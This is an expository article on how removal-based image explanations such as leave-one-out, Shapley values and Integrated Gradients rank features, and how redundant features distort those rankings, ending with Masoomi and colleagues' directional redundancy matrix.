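# Ranking image features by redundancy, and whether the ranking reflects what the model uses

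## How an image explanation ranks features by removing them

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for every label it has learned, such as "dog" or "cat". To find out why a picture got its label, researchers often compute a feature attribution, which gives each part of the picture a number for how much it influenced the score. These numbers can be shown as a heat map over the picture or sorted from high to low to form a ranking. The usual way to get them is removal, which means covering a part, running the classifier again and noting how the score changes. Suppose a model can recognise a dog from either ear. The score stays the same when one ear is covered, because the other is still visible, but drops sharply when both are covered. It is not obvious whether the heat map should then mark both ears as important, or one, or neither. The ordinary ranking scores each feature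 by its individual influence on the output. *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative that starts from the same removal procedure but ranks features by whether they still matter once other features are present, so features that repeat one another rank lower.

### Features and baselines

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran an early version of the procedure. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded, at each position, the probability the network gave the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

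A feature is a pixel, or a group of pixels such as a square, that one keeps or removes as a unit. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and removing one rarely matters much. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) also warns that choosing pixels one at a time can leave a highly fragmented region. It offers a variant that uses superpixels as the features, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, represents an image as a string of ones and zeros that mark each superpixel as present or absent, though the classifier still works on three colour values per pixel.

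Patch size affects both the look of the map and the number of times the model must run. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) repeats the covering test on the same picture with masks from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and chooses 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance, which is a judgement about how the map looks. According to *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a study of very large images, covering square patches of side $w$ one by one on an image of side $L$ takes $1+(L/w)^2$ runs of the model. That is 197 runs for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and 16,385 for an image of about a billion pixels (32,768 on a side) with 256-pixel patches. Masoomi and colleagues used 196 features for each image in MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side) and 255 for each image in CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side), or about four pixels per feature.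 Patch size also determines whether the puzzle about the ears arises, because covering both ears with one patch removes them together and the score falls.

A classifier that expects a full image cannot process one with missing pixels, so removed pixels are replaced with a baseline, such as black, grey, a blurred copy of the region or the mean colour of the data. None of these is neutral. Black fails on MNIST, where the background is already black. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the pixel always gets a score of zero, even though the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that zero has no physical meaning in thermal satellite and aerial images. Blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so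 Covert and colleagues do not count it as full removal.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can put the removed feature back. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "husky" because of snow in the background. When the snow is removed, the generator fills the space with more snow, so the test shows little change even though the classifier depended on the snow.

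Picard and colleagues also measured how much information common baselines remove. They filled whole images with nothing but the baseline and found that, for most baselines, the model still confidently predicted some class. A grey rectangle that looks empty to a person may therefore still act as evidence for a class in the model's computation. They then compared how far each baseline lowers the model's raw scores and how far it moves the image away from the kind of data the model was trained on. Existing baselines that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. Picard and colleagues instead compute a baseline for each model by optimising an image so that the activations feeding the last layer are near zero. This improved the trade-off, though the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best such image. A removal score therefore always measures the effect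 of replacing a feature with one particular baseline, and a fall in the score may come partly from the altered image being unlike the training data.

### The three choices in a removal-based explanation

Covert and colleagues showed that 26 published explanation methods share one procedure and vary in three choices. The first is how to remove features, which for images mostly means choosing the baseline. The second is which model behaviour to measure as features are removed or restored. The third is how to summarise those measurements for each feature. The options for each choice can be combined freely, which they demonstrated by building and testing 80 combinations, 68 of them new.

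The second choice is the utility function. Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features in an image and $S$ any subset of them. The utility function $u(S)$ is the model's score for its predicted class when only the features in $S$ are kept and the baseline fills the rest. $u(D)$ is the score on the original image, and $u(\varnothing)$ is the score on an image of pure baseline, which need not be zero. Some methods use the model's error against the true label instead, which measures something different. When the prediction is wrong, a feature that raises the score of the predicted class may well raise the error too. The result can also depend on where in the network the effect is measured. In a photograph of a car studied by Zeiler and Fergus, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

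A utility function is too large to show in full, because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$ for the 196 features of an MNIST digit. The summary step reduces the function either to one score per feature, called attribution, or to a single set of influential features, called selection. The two most important scores here are leave-one-out and the Shapley value.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

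Leave-one-out is the drop in $u$ when one removes a single feature from the full image:

$$\text{LOO}_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus's sliding square is of this type. It needs one run of the model per feature, plus one on the intact image.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Treat the features as players who enter one at a time. When feature $i$ enters and the set $S$ is already there, the score changes by $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$, the feature's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all orders in which the features could enter:

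$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$, $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $d!$ orders altogether.

Take a dog photograph cut into two patches, the face and the body, with these invented values:

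| Patches kept | $u$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| face only | 0.6 |
| body only | 0.3 |
| both | 0.9 |

Leave-one-out gives the face $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ and the body $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two possible orders. The face adds $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ if it enters first and $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ if it enters second, so its value is 0.55. The body adds 0.2 when first and 0.3 when second, so its value is 0.25.

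The Shapley values sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the original image (0.9) and the pure baseline (0.1). The leave-one-out scores sum to 0.9 because face and body together add 0.1 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Leave-one-out credits that 0.1 to both patches, while the Shapley values split it between them. When two features overlap, leave-one-out gives them too little credit, as with the ears, which each get a score of zero.

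The property that the scores add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$ is called efficiency. Covert and colleagues list others, including symmetry (two features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores) and the dummy property (a feature that never changes $u$ gets zero). Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry and the dummy property but not efficiency. If a model responds to the two ears in exactly the same way, symmetry requires them to have the same score, whatever its size, so a symmetric method cannot mark only one ear.

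The exact Shapley value takes a lot of computation because its formula runs over every subset of features, so in practice researchers estimate it. They either sample random orders of the features or use KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets. Masoomi and colleagues used both methods.

### From scores to a ranking

Sorting features by their individual influence gives a ranking. Under either score, the face comes first and the body second. Sorting discards the size of the gaps, so scores of 0.55 and 0.54 would give the same order as 0.55 and 0.25. The order also depends on how negative scores are treated. The *Grad-CAM* appendix shows image regions where covering them raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because they contain evidence for another class. Sorting by signed value puts such regions at the bottom, below patches that have no effect, while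 sorting by absolute value can put them near the top. Selection methods return an unordered set of features instead, such as the smallest set whose utility reaches a chosen threshold.

Different methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, and conclude that a ranking is meaningful only relative to those choices. That seems right, but even when the choices are stated, some rankings can be better than others, because one can compare each ranking with the model's behaviour.

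### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, is a separate property. For the husky classifier that relies on snow, a heat map centred on the dog's face would be plausible but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, and it applies unchanged to images. They argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though none of the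 highlights would reflect its reasoning. They also expect no explanation to be faithful on every input, because explanations lose information by simplifying the model, so they call for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

A heat map can be tested on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the map as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others. One can check these claims by erasing the top-ranked parts and seeing whether the decision changes, which deletion and insertion curves do step by step. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that this practice assumes the parts contribute independently, but they don't endorse that assumption. A model that can rely on either ear violates it, because each ear's contribution depends on whether the other is visible.

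## Why scores of individual influence go wrong when features repeat each other

Suppose a classifier scores a photograph for "dog", and the photograph consists of three patches. Patch a shows the left ear, patch b the right ear and patch c the tail. The score is 0.7 if at least one ear is visible, plus 0.3 if the tail is visible. This toy model is small enough to list the whole utility function:

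| Patches kept | $u$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a, or b, or both | 0.7 |
| c only | 0.3 |
| a and c, or b and c | 1.0 |
| all three | 1.0 |

Under leave-one-out, both ears, a and b, get 0, because covering either one leaves the other ear and the tail, which still score 1.0. Covering the tail, c, lowers the score to 0.7, so c gets 0.3. The ranking therefore puts the tail first and the ears last, although the ears account for 0.7 of the total. That 0.7 is missing from the map, where the three scores add up to only 0.3. Someone looking at a bright tail and two dark ears could easily conclude that the model ignores the dog's head.

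The Shapley value does better here. Whichever ear enters first adds 0.7, and the other ear adds nothing. Each ear enters before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.35. The tail adds 0.3 whenever it enters, so it gets 0.3. The scores add up to 1.0, and each ear ranks above the tail.

### Credit dilution

That ranking depends on having only two ears. If $k$ interchangeable patches replace a and b, and any one of them is enough for the model, each patch comes first among them in $1/k$ of the orderings, so its Shapley value is $0.7/k$.

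| Interchangeable patches | Leave-one-out, each copy | Shapley value, each copy | Patch c, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With three or more copies, the tail also ranks first under the Shapley value. In general, a unique feature worth $v$ ranks above each of $k$ copies that are together worth $w$ when $k > w/v$, and here $w/v$ is 2.33.

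Photographs contain many near-copies, such as the patches of a lawn or a brick wall. The number of near-copies also depends on the size of the patches. Suppose each ear is cut into four smaller patches, and any one of the eight is still enough for the model. Each then gets $0.7/8 \approx 0.09$, less than a third of the tail's score, though the model and the photograph have not changed.

The copies in this example at least keep their total of 0.7, because the tail's contribution doesn't depend on the ears. When features work together, duplication can move credit from the copies to other features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote an example about beetles whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if they carry a particular mutation. The outcome is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise.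 With one possible mutation, the Shapley value gives temperature and mutation 0.5 each. If the beetle carries a second mutation with the same effect, temperature gets 0.67 and each mutation gets 0.17, so the total for the mutations falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

Kumar and colleagues use the beetles to question whether credit should be shared at all. They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of explanation, in which people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Temperature is necessary for the long wings and neither mutation is, so a good explanation names the temperature. By that standard, the zeros that leave-one-out gives the ears are defensible, because the model needs neither ear in particular. But it does need one of them, and separate scores for single patches cannot show that.

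In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) make the opposite complaint to dilution, that the Shapley value gives redundant features too much credit. In their example, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome $Y$ is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two don't help predict $Y$. If a feature's contribution is the additional variation in $Y$ that it explains, the Shapley values of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. $X_2$ still gets credit because it adds something whenever it enters before $X_3$, and $X_1$ does because it adds something when it enters before both of the others.

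Zheng and Raskutti replace the average over orders with the minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing in even one situation. In the three-patch example this gives 0, 0 and 0.3, the same as leave-one-out. They want the smallest set of features that preserves the full value, and they note that their rule finds it only under a uniqueness assumption. Exact copies violate that assumption. In the example, {a, c} and {b, c} both preserve the full score of 1.0, but the rule keeps only c, which scores 0.3.

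Shapley values can also rank a feature that never affects the decision above features that do. Suppose the toy model outputs "dog" whenever its score exceeds 0.5. One ear is enough for that output, and the tail never changes it. Yet with three interchangeable ear patches, the Shapley value of the score ranks the tail first. Explaining the decision instead of the score doesn't rule out this problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a similar misordering occurs for Boolean functions, whose output is yes or no. The paper counts a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule that accounts for the prediction. For any number of variables, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

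### Saturation in gradient methods

Gradient methods do not cover anything. They use calculus to find how fast the score changes as an input value changes slightly. To apply them to the toy model, let $x_a$ run from 0, where the baseline has fully replaced patch a, to 1, where the patch is fully present, and do the same for the other two. One continuous version of the model is

$$f(x) = 0.7\,\min(1,\; x_a + x_b) + 0.3\,x_c .$$

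On the full image, $x_a + x_b = 2$, well past the point where the first term stops growing. Making the left ear slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so its gradient is 0. The right ear's gradient is also 0, and the tail's is 0.3. These gradients equal the leave-one-out scores. Researchers use the term saturation for cases like this, where there is more than enough evidence for a class to flatten the score, and the gradient vanishes for the features that supply that evidence.

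Saturation can also occur within one feature. If a half-faded ear already produces the full 0.7, the gradient at full strength is 0 even when the photograph has only one ear. Leave-one-out avoids this error because it removes the ear completely. It fails only when something else in the image can make up for the missing ear.

Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, addresses saturation by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline image $x'$ to the real one:

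$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt .$$

In the toy model, Integrated Gradients fades in all three patches together. At time $t$ the two ears sum to $2t$, so each ear has a gradient of 0.7 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards. The integral is 0.35 for each ear and 0.3 for the tail, the same as the Shapley values. With $k$ copies, the first term saturates at $t = 1/k$ and each copy gets $0.7/k$. Integrated Gradients thus removes the false zeros but introduces dilution. Like Shapley values, it satisfies efficiency, which Sarpong and Commey list as completeness, so copies that share a fixed total equally each get less as their number grows.

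### Redundancy in the model and in the data

The ears are redundant because either one is enough for the model. Features can also be redundant because of the data, when two patches nearly always look alike but the model uses only one of them. Covering the patches distinguishes the two cases. If either patch is enough, covering one leaves the score unchanged and covering both lowers it. If the model uses only one, covering that patch lowers the score even when the other is visible.

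Suppose a classifier for "boat" takes photographs with two patches at the bottom, p on the left and q on the right. The model uses only p, and outputs 0.8 if p shows water and 0.2 otherwise. In the training photographs, the two patches always match, and both show water in half of the photographs. For a photograph with water in both patches, the model outputs 0.8.

Suppose first that we remove a patch by painting it grey, which the model treats as "no water". The score is 0.8 with p and 0.2 without it, whether or not q is removed. So the Shapley values are 0.6 for p and 0 for q.

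Removal by conditional expectation works differently. The value of a set of features is the model's average score over all images that agree with the photograph on those features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

With nothing kept, this is the average over all photographs, 0.5. It is 0.8 with p kept. It is also 0.8 with only q kept, because every photograph with water on the right also has water on the left.

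| Patches kept | Grey baseline | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| p only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| q only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The Shapley values are now 0.15 for each patch, so q gets as much credit as p although the model never uses it. q still gets credit if the patches agree in only 90 per cent of photographs. Keeping q alone then gives 0.74, and the Shapley values are 0.18 for p and 0.12 for q.

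The extra credit for q comes from conditioning on the kept patches. One can instead fill removed patches with random samples from the dataset, ignoring what the kept patches show. Sarpong and Commey call the result the marginal value function. It starts from the same average of 0.5 but assigns 0.3 to p and 0 to q. Marginal and conditional removal agree only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring patches of a photograph never are.

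A method's name does not always show which kind of removal it uses. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP is defined with the conditional expectation, but its algorithm assumes that features are independent and samples the missing ones without regard to those kept. So in practice it never gives credit to a feature that has no effect of its own on the model.

### The dispute over which removal is right

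Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the indirect influence debate. To support conditional removal, they cite Adler and colleagues (2018), who measure a feature's information content by how well the other features predict it. On that view, giving q credit is useful. The standard example is redlining, where a decision rule that doesn't use race can still discriminate by using a proxy for it, such as an address. An auditor checking whether a model's decisions track race wants an explanation that shows the connection.

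Merrick and Taly (2019) object that it is paradoxical to give influence to an input q that the model ignores. Someone who learns that q matters would expect that editing q could change the model's score, but it can't.

Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. It needs a separate distribution for every subset of features, so in practice someone has to build a second model of the data, and the explanation then depends on both models. For images, the second model fills gaps with plausible content, which is why a generator put the snow back behind the husky. Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. If a dataset contains an exact copy of a feature, leaving the copy out changes the Shapley values of all the features, even when the two versions of the model give identical outputs on every real input. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of effectively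 the same model would produce different scores if one listed the copy and the other omitted it.

To get around this, Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to drop the symmetry requirement and average only over orders in which each feature enters before anything it is known to cause. An exact copy known to be an effect of the original then gets a score of zero, and the other scores stay as they were before the copy was added. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes. The method is also harder to apply to images, since neither ear causes the other and they have no obvious order.

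Baseline and marginal removal have the opposite problem, because they feed the model inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is always the product of the first two. Replacing only that column produces rows that cannot exist, and the model's output on such rows has little to do with what it learned. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who exploited this by building models that discriminate on ordinary inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations looked fair.

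Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22 and recommend against Shapley values as a general measure of importance. That seems too pessimistic, because the two kinds of removal measure different things. Baseline removal measures which patches affect the model's computation, while conditional removal measures which patches carry information about the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. A faithful explanation, in the sense of one that reflects what the output depends on, requires baseline removal, so crediting q is an error for that purpose. Baseline removal still produces unfamiliar inputs, but that is a problem with how the measurement is taken, and a better baseline can reduce it.

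The distinction is also less clear in trained networks than in the boat example. If p and q always match in the training photographs, training does little to favor p over q, and the network may well learn to use both. The model is then redundant as well as the data, and baseline removal gives the same zeros or diluted scores as it did for the ears.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Explanation Reliability Index, which can be applied to any explanation method. It measures how far an explanation moves after a change that ought not to matter. One such change is adding a redundant feature. Others include slight noise in the input, a small update to the model and a mild shift in the data. The score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where the drift $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations before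 and after the change. A score of 1 means the explanation did not move.

For the last of these they build a second feature out of the first:

$$x_j = \alpha\, x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; Z ,$$

where $Z$ is independent noise. At $\alpha = 0$ the two features are unrelated, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the second becomes a copy of the first. Their axiom, redundancy-collapse consistency, compares two explanations. For one, they explain the input with both features and delete the entry for $x_j$. For the other, they merge $x_j$ into $x_i$ and explain the merged input afresh. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the distance between the two must shrink to zero. The idea is that a model which receives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not appear to care less about temperature than a model which receives it once.

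When they raised $\alpha$ step by step on synthetic data, SHAP (in a version for neural networks called DeepSHAP), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network, all grew unstable. The scores of two statistical dependence measures rose as the copies became more alike. Only MCIR, the group's own method, stayed close to zero drift throughout. They also measured redundancy drift on brain recordings (EEG), on motion-sensor data for recognising activities, and on Norwegian electricity demand:

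| Method | EEG | Activity | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random scores | 7.09 | 31.79 | 5.65 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A drift of 1 corresponds to a reliability score of 0.5. SHAP had the lowest drift of the standard methods on all three datasets, which is a little surprising because much of the criticism is aimed at it.

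These figures are weak evidence about redundancy itself. Slight input noise produced almost the same drift as redundancy, which Sengupta and colleagues describe as a dominant failure mode. For Integrated Gradients on EEG, drift was 1.00 under noise and 0.97 under redundancy. In a different test, they report a drift of −0.29 for SHAP under model updates on the activity data, which is impossible for an average distance. Small differences between the methods don't support strong conclusions.

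In a simpler experiment, closer to the three-patch example, they duplicated one sensor channel in activity data and compared the scores of the original and the copy. Integrated Gradients gave them 0.42 and 0.40, SHAP 0.33 and 0.31, and DeepLIFT 0.38 and 0.36. A method that splits credit between copies would produce near-equal pairs like these.

Sengupta and colleagues ran only one test on natural images, applying Integrated Gradients to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The explanations were very stable under noise (reliability score 0.992) and across training checkpoints (0.987). The score was lower under redundancy, at 0.812, which corresponds to a drift of about 0.23. Despite the high stability scores, the deletion curve did not fall steadily. They conclude that the method concentrates too much on edges and textures, and that a reliable explanation can be inaccurate.

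The conclusion is right, but the point about edges does not support it. A small network may well depend on edges, in which case a map of edges would be faithful even if people would prefer to see the whole animal. The deletion curve is better evidence, though it also has problems when pixels repeat each other. The clearest support is a case that Sengupta and colleagues give, in which a method that returns the same scores for every image never drifts and so gets a perfect 1, even though the features it picked out were useless for prediction.

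### The axiom on the three-patch example

With both ears in place, the Shapley values are 0.35 for each ear, a and b, and 0.3 for c. Deleting the entry for b leaves a at 0.35, but merging the ears into one patch and recomputing gives that patch 0.7, with c still at 0.3. The ear's entry differs by 0.35, so the Shapley value fails the axiom. Leave-one-out fails by more, since its entry for a changes from 0 to 0.7.

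To pass, a method would have to give ear a the full 0.7 while b is still there. The ears are identical, so b must also get 0.7, and the scores then add up to 1.7 for an image whose score is 1.0. With $k$ copies they add up to $0.7k + 0.3$. No method can satisfy both this axiom and efficiency, the requirement that scores sum to the output, unless it treats identical patches differently. SHAP fails here because it satisfies efficiency, which its users generally want, so a better algorithm for estimating it would not help.

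In an appendix, Sengupta and colleagues use a weaker version of the axiom, which only requires two perfect copies to get equal scores. The Shapley values of the ears meet this requirement. To show that SHAP can still fail it, they apply DeepSHAP to a model that multiplies two features, using a background sample in which the features have different averages. If both features equal 1 in the input and their background averages are 0.2 and 0.6, their scores differ by 0.4. But features that were copies of each other throughout the data would have the same average, and their scores would be equal, so the example shows the effect of an uneven background more than the effect of redundancy.

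Giving copies equal credit also assumes an answer to the dispute about p and q. Sengupta and colleagues criticize DeepLIFT because, in a model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with $x_1 = x_2$, it credits the features in the ratio $w_1 : w_2$. But if $w_2$ is zero, the model uses only $x_1$, and a faithful explanation should show this. The index would penalize a method that correctly shows that the boat classifier ignores the right-hand patch.

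Their preference for MCIR needs the same scrutiny. They introduced the method in earlier work and designed it to be invariant to redundant inputs. They state that its zero drift holds by construction, so the zeros in the table follow from the definition and are not an empirical finding. MCIR multiplies each feature's score by a ratio whose numerator is the information the feature adds about the outcome once its closest correlates are known. For two exact copies, that information is zero because each copy fully predicts the other. Both ears would therefore score zero, as under leave-one-out, and merging them into one feature would restore the credit. Under the stricter version of the axiom, that change is a large drift, which is hard to reconcile with the reported zero.

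The value of each patch on its own, $u(\{i\}) - u(\varnothing)$, is a much simpler score that does pass the stricter version on this example. It gives 0.7 to each ear and 0.3 to the tail, and the merged ears also get 0.7. Extra copies no longer push the ears below the tail, but they do fill the top of the ranking, so with seven copies the tail comes eighth. Someone who kept only the two highest-ranked patches would have two ears and a score of 0.7, while an ear and the tail would give 1.0.

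## What it means for one image feature to be redundant given another

Choosing an ear and the tail over two ears requires knowing that the second ear adds nothing once the first is visible. A list with one score per patch cannot express this, because it is a fact about a pair of patches. Masoomi and colleagues record such facts in a matrix with one entry for every ordered pair of features.

### Conditional influence

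To fill in the entries for a feature $j$, they restrict the utility function to sets that contain $j$:

$$u_j(S) = \begin{cases} u(S) & \text{if } j \in S,\\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S.\end{cases}$$

They then apply the Shapley formula to $u_j$ and read off the score of each other feature $i$. Sets without $j$ contribute nothing, because $u_j$ is zero both before and after $i$ enters. That leaves

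$$E^2(i \mid j) = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}\\ j \in S}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr).$$

The conditional influence of $i$ given $j$ is the part of $i$'s Shapley value that comes from sets that already contain $j$. Feature $j$ enters before $i$ in half of all orders. The conditional influence is the sum of $i$'s contributions in those orders divided by the number of all orders, so the average contribution of $i$ after $j$ has entered is twice the conditional influence.

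In the three-patch example, the sets that contain b but not a are {b}, with weight 1/6, and {b, c}, with weight 1/3. The left ear (a) adds nothing to either, so its conditional influence given the right ear (b) is 0. Given the tail (c), the left ear adds 0.7 to {c}, which has weight 1/6, and nothing to {b, c}, so its influence is $0.7/6 \approx 0.117$. The tail adds 0.3 to both {a} and {a, b}, so its influence given the left ear is $0.3 \times (1/6 + 1/3) = 0.15$.

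| Influence of | given a | given b | given c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (left ear) | – | 0 | 0.117 |
| b (right ear) | 0 | – | 0.117 |
| c (tail) | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |

Masoomi and colleagues propose the restriction as a way to extend any removal-based score to pairs, but it gives little information with the simpler scores. Leave-one-out removes only $i$ from the full image, so $j$ is always present and the score of $i$ is the same for every $j$. If the score is the value of each patch on its own, every entry is zero, because an image that shows only $i$ does not contain $j$. The Shapley value gives informative entries because it uses sets of every size.

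### Directional and mutual redundancy

Feature $i$ is directionally redundant with respect to $j$ if $E^2(i \mid j) = 0$. Two features are mutually redundant if each is directionally redundant with respect to the other. The two ears are mutually redundant, but neither is redundant given the tail.

Redundancy can also hold in only one direction. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 when only the face is visible, 0.4 when only an ear is visible, 0.9 when both are, and 0 when neither is. With two features, the single relevant set has weight 1/2. The ear's influence given the face is $\tfrac12(0.9 - 0.9) = 0$, and the face's influence given the ear is $\tfrac12(0.9 - 0.4) = 0.25$. So the ear is redundant given the face, but not vice versa. The ear's ordinary Shapley value is 0.2, which comes entirely from the order in which the ear is added first.

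Masoomi and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a film review, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a neural network classified as negative. They found that "worst" and "awful" were mutually redundant. The word "surprisingly" had a large negative Shapley value, as if it were strong evidence for a positive review. However, it had no influence given "worst", while "worst" kept its influence given "surprisingly". Someone who saw only the Shapley values would overestimate how much "surprisingly" mattered.

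### Redundant or merely irrelevant

If we add a fourth patch to the dog photograph, showing sky, and it contributes zero to every set, then its conditional influence given any other patch is also zero. The definition therefore makes the sky redundant with respect to the ears and the tail, even though they supply nothing that the sky would otherwise have supplied. Two patches of sky are also mutually redundant, just like the two ears. The same thing happened in the film review, where "the" and "movie" had Shapley values of zero and no influence given any other word.

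The definition therefore counts both the ears and the sky as redundant, even though either ear can substitute for the other and the sky doesn't affect the score. The matrix still contains some information about the difference, because the ears keep an influence of 0.117 given the sky, the same as given the tail. A more direct check is to cover the whole group. Covering both ears lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.3, while covering all the sky leaves it at 1.0. The distinction matters most for images with large blank areas, such as the black background of an MNIST digit.

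Masoomi and colleagues describe mutually redundant features as interchangeable. Two patches of sky are interchangeable in a trivial sense, but the word could lead a reader to think that the model needs at least one of them.

### Gains and losses that cancel

The conditional influence is a weighted sum, so it can be zero when positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph for "husky", and three patches show fur, snow and the dog's face. Adding the snow patch raises the husky score when only the fur is visible, but lowers it when the face is visible too, because some of the probability moves to "wolf".

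| Patches kept | $u$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| fur | 0.3 |
| snow | 0.2 |
| face | 0.5 |
| fur and snow | 0.7 |
| fur and face | 0.9 |
| snow and face | 0.2 |
| all three | 0.7 |

Adding the snow raises the score by 0.4 when only the fur is visible and lowers it by 0.2 when the fur and face are both visible. Its influence given the fur is $0.4/6 - 0.2/3 = 0$, so it counts as redundant given the fur. Yet covering the snow in the full photograph raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9.

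If $u$ is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the score, the terms cannot cancel. Each term is zero or positive, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. "Redundant given $j$" then means that adding $i$ to any set that already contains $j$ does not change the score. The same condition could be required for any $u$ by replacing the sum with the largest absolute change, but that would mean searching an exponential number of sets. Sampling sets could show that a change exists but could not prove that none does.

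### Redundancy that takes two other patches

Suppose another classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 1 if the face is visible or if both the body and the tail are visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering the face in the full photograph leaves the score at 1, because the body and tail are still visible.

The face nevertheless has a conditional influence of $1/6 \approx 0.167$ given the body, since it adds 1 when only the body is present, and the same influence given the tail. So the face is redundant given the body and tail together but not given either alone, and no entry of the matrix shows this. The matrix does correctly show that the body and the tail are each redundant given the face.

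Photographs probably contain many cases like this. The fur around a small patch may be able to replace it even if no single neighbouring patch can. Masoomi and colleagues describe an extension that conditions on several features at once, by setting $u$ to zero unless all of them are present. In the example, this correctly gives the face an influence of 0 given the body and tail. But for the 196 features of an MNIST digit, the matrix has 38,416 entries, and conditioning on two features at a time would need a table of about 7.5 million. Their experiments condition on only one feature at a time.

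### How small counts as zero

The output of a neural network is almost never exactly constant, so in practice a conditional influence is small rather than zero, and deciding which features are redundant requires a cut-off. Masoomi and colleagues count $i$ as redundant given $j$ when $|E^2(i \mid j)|$ is at most $10^{-5}$. They used this cut-off for all seven of their datasets and report that about half of all ordered pairs generally counted as redundant.

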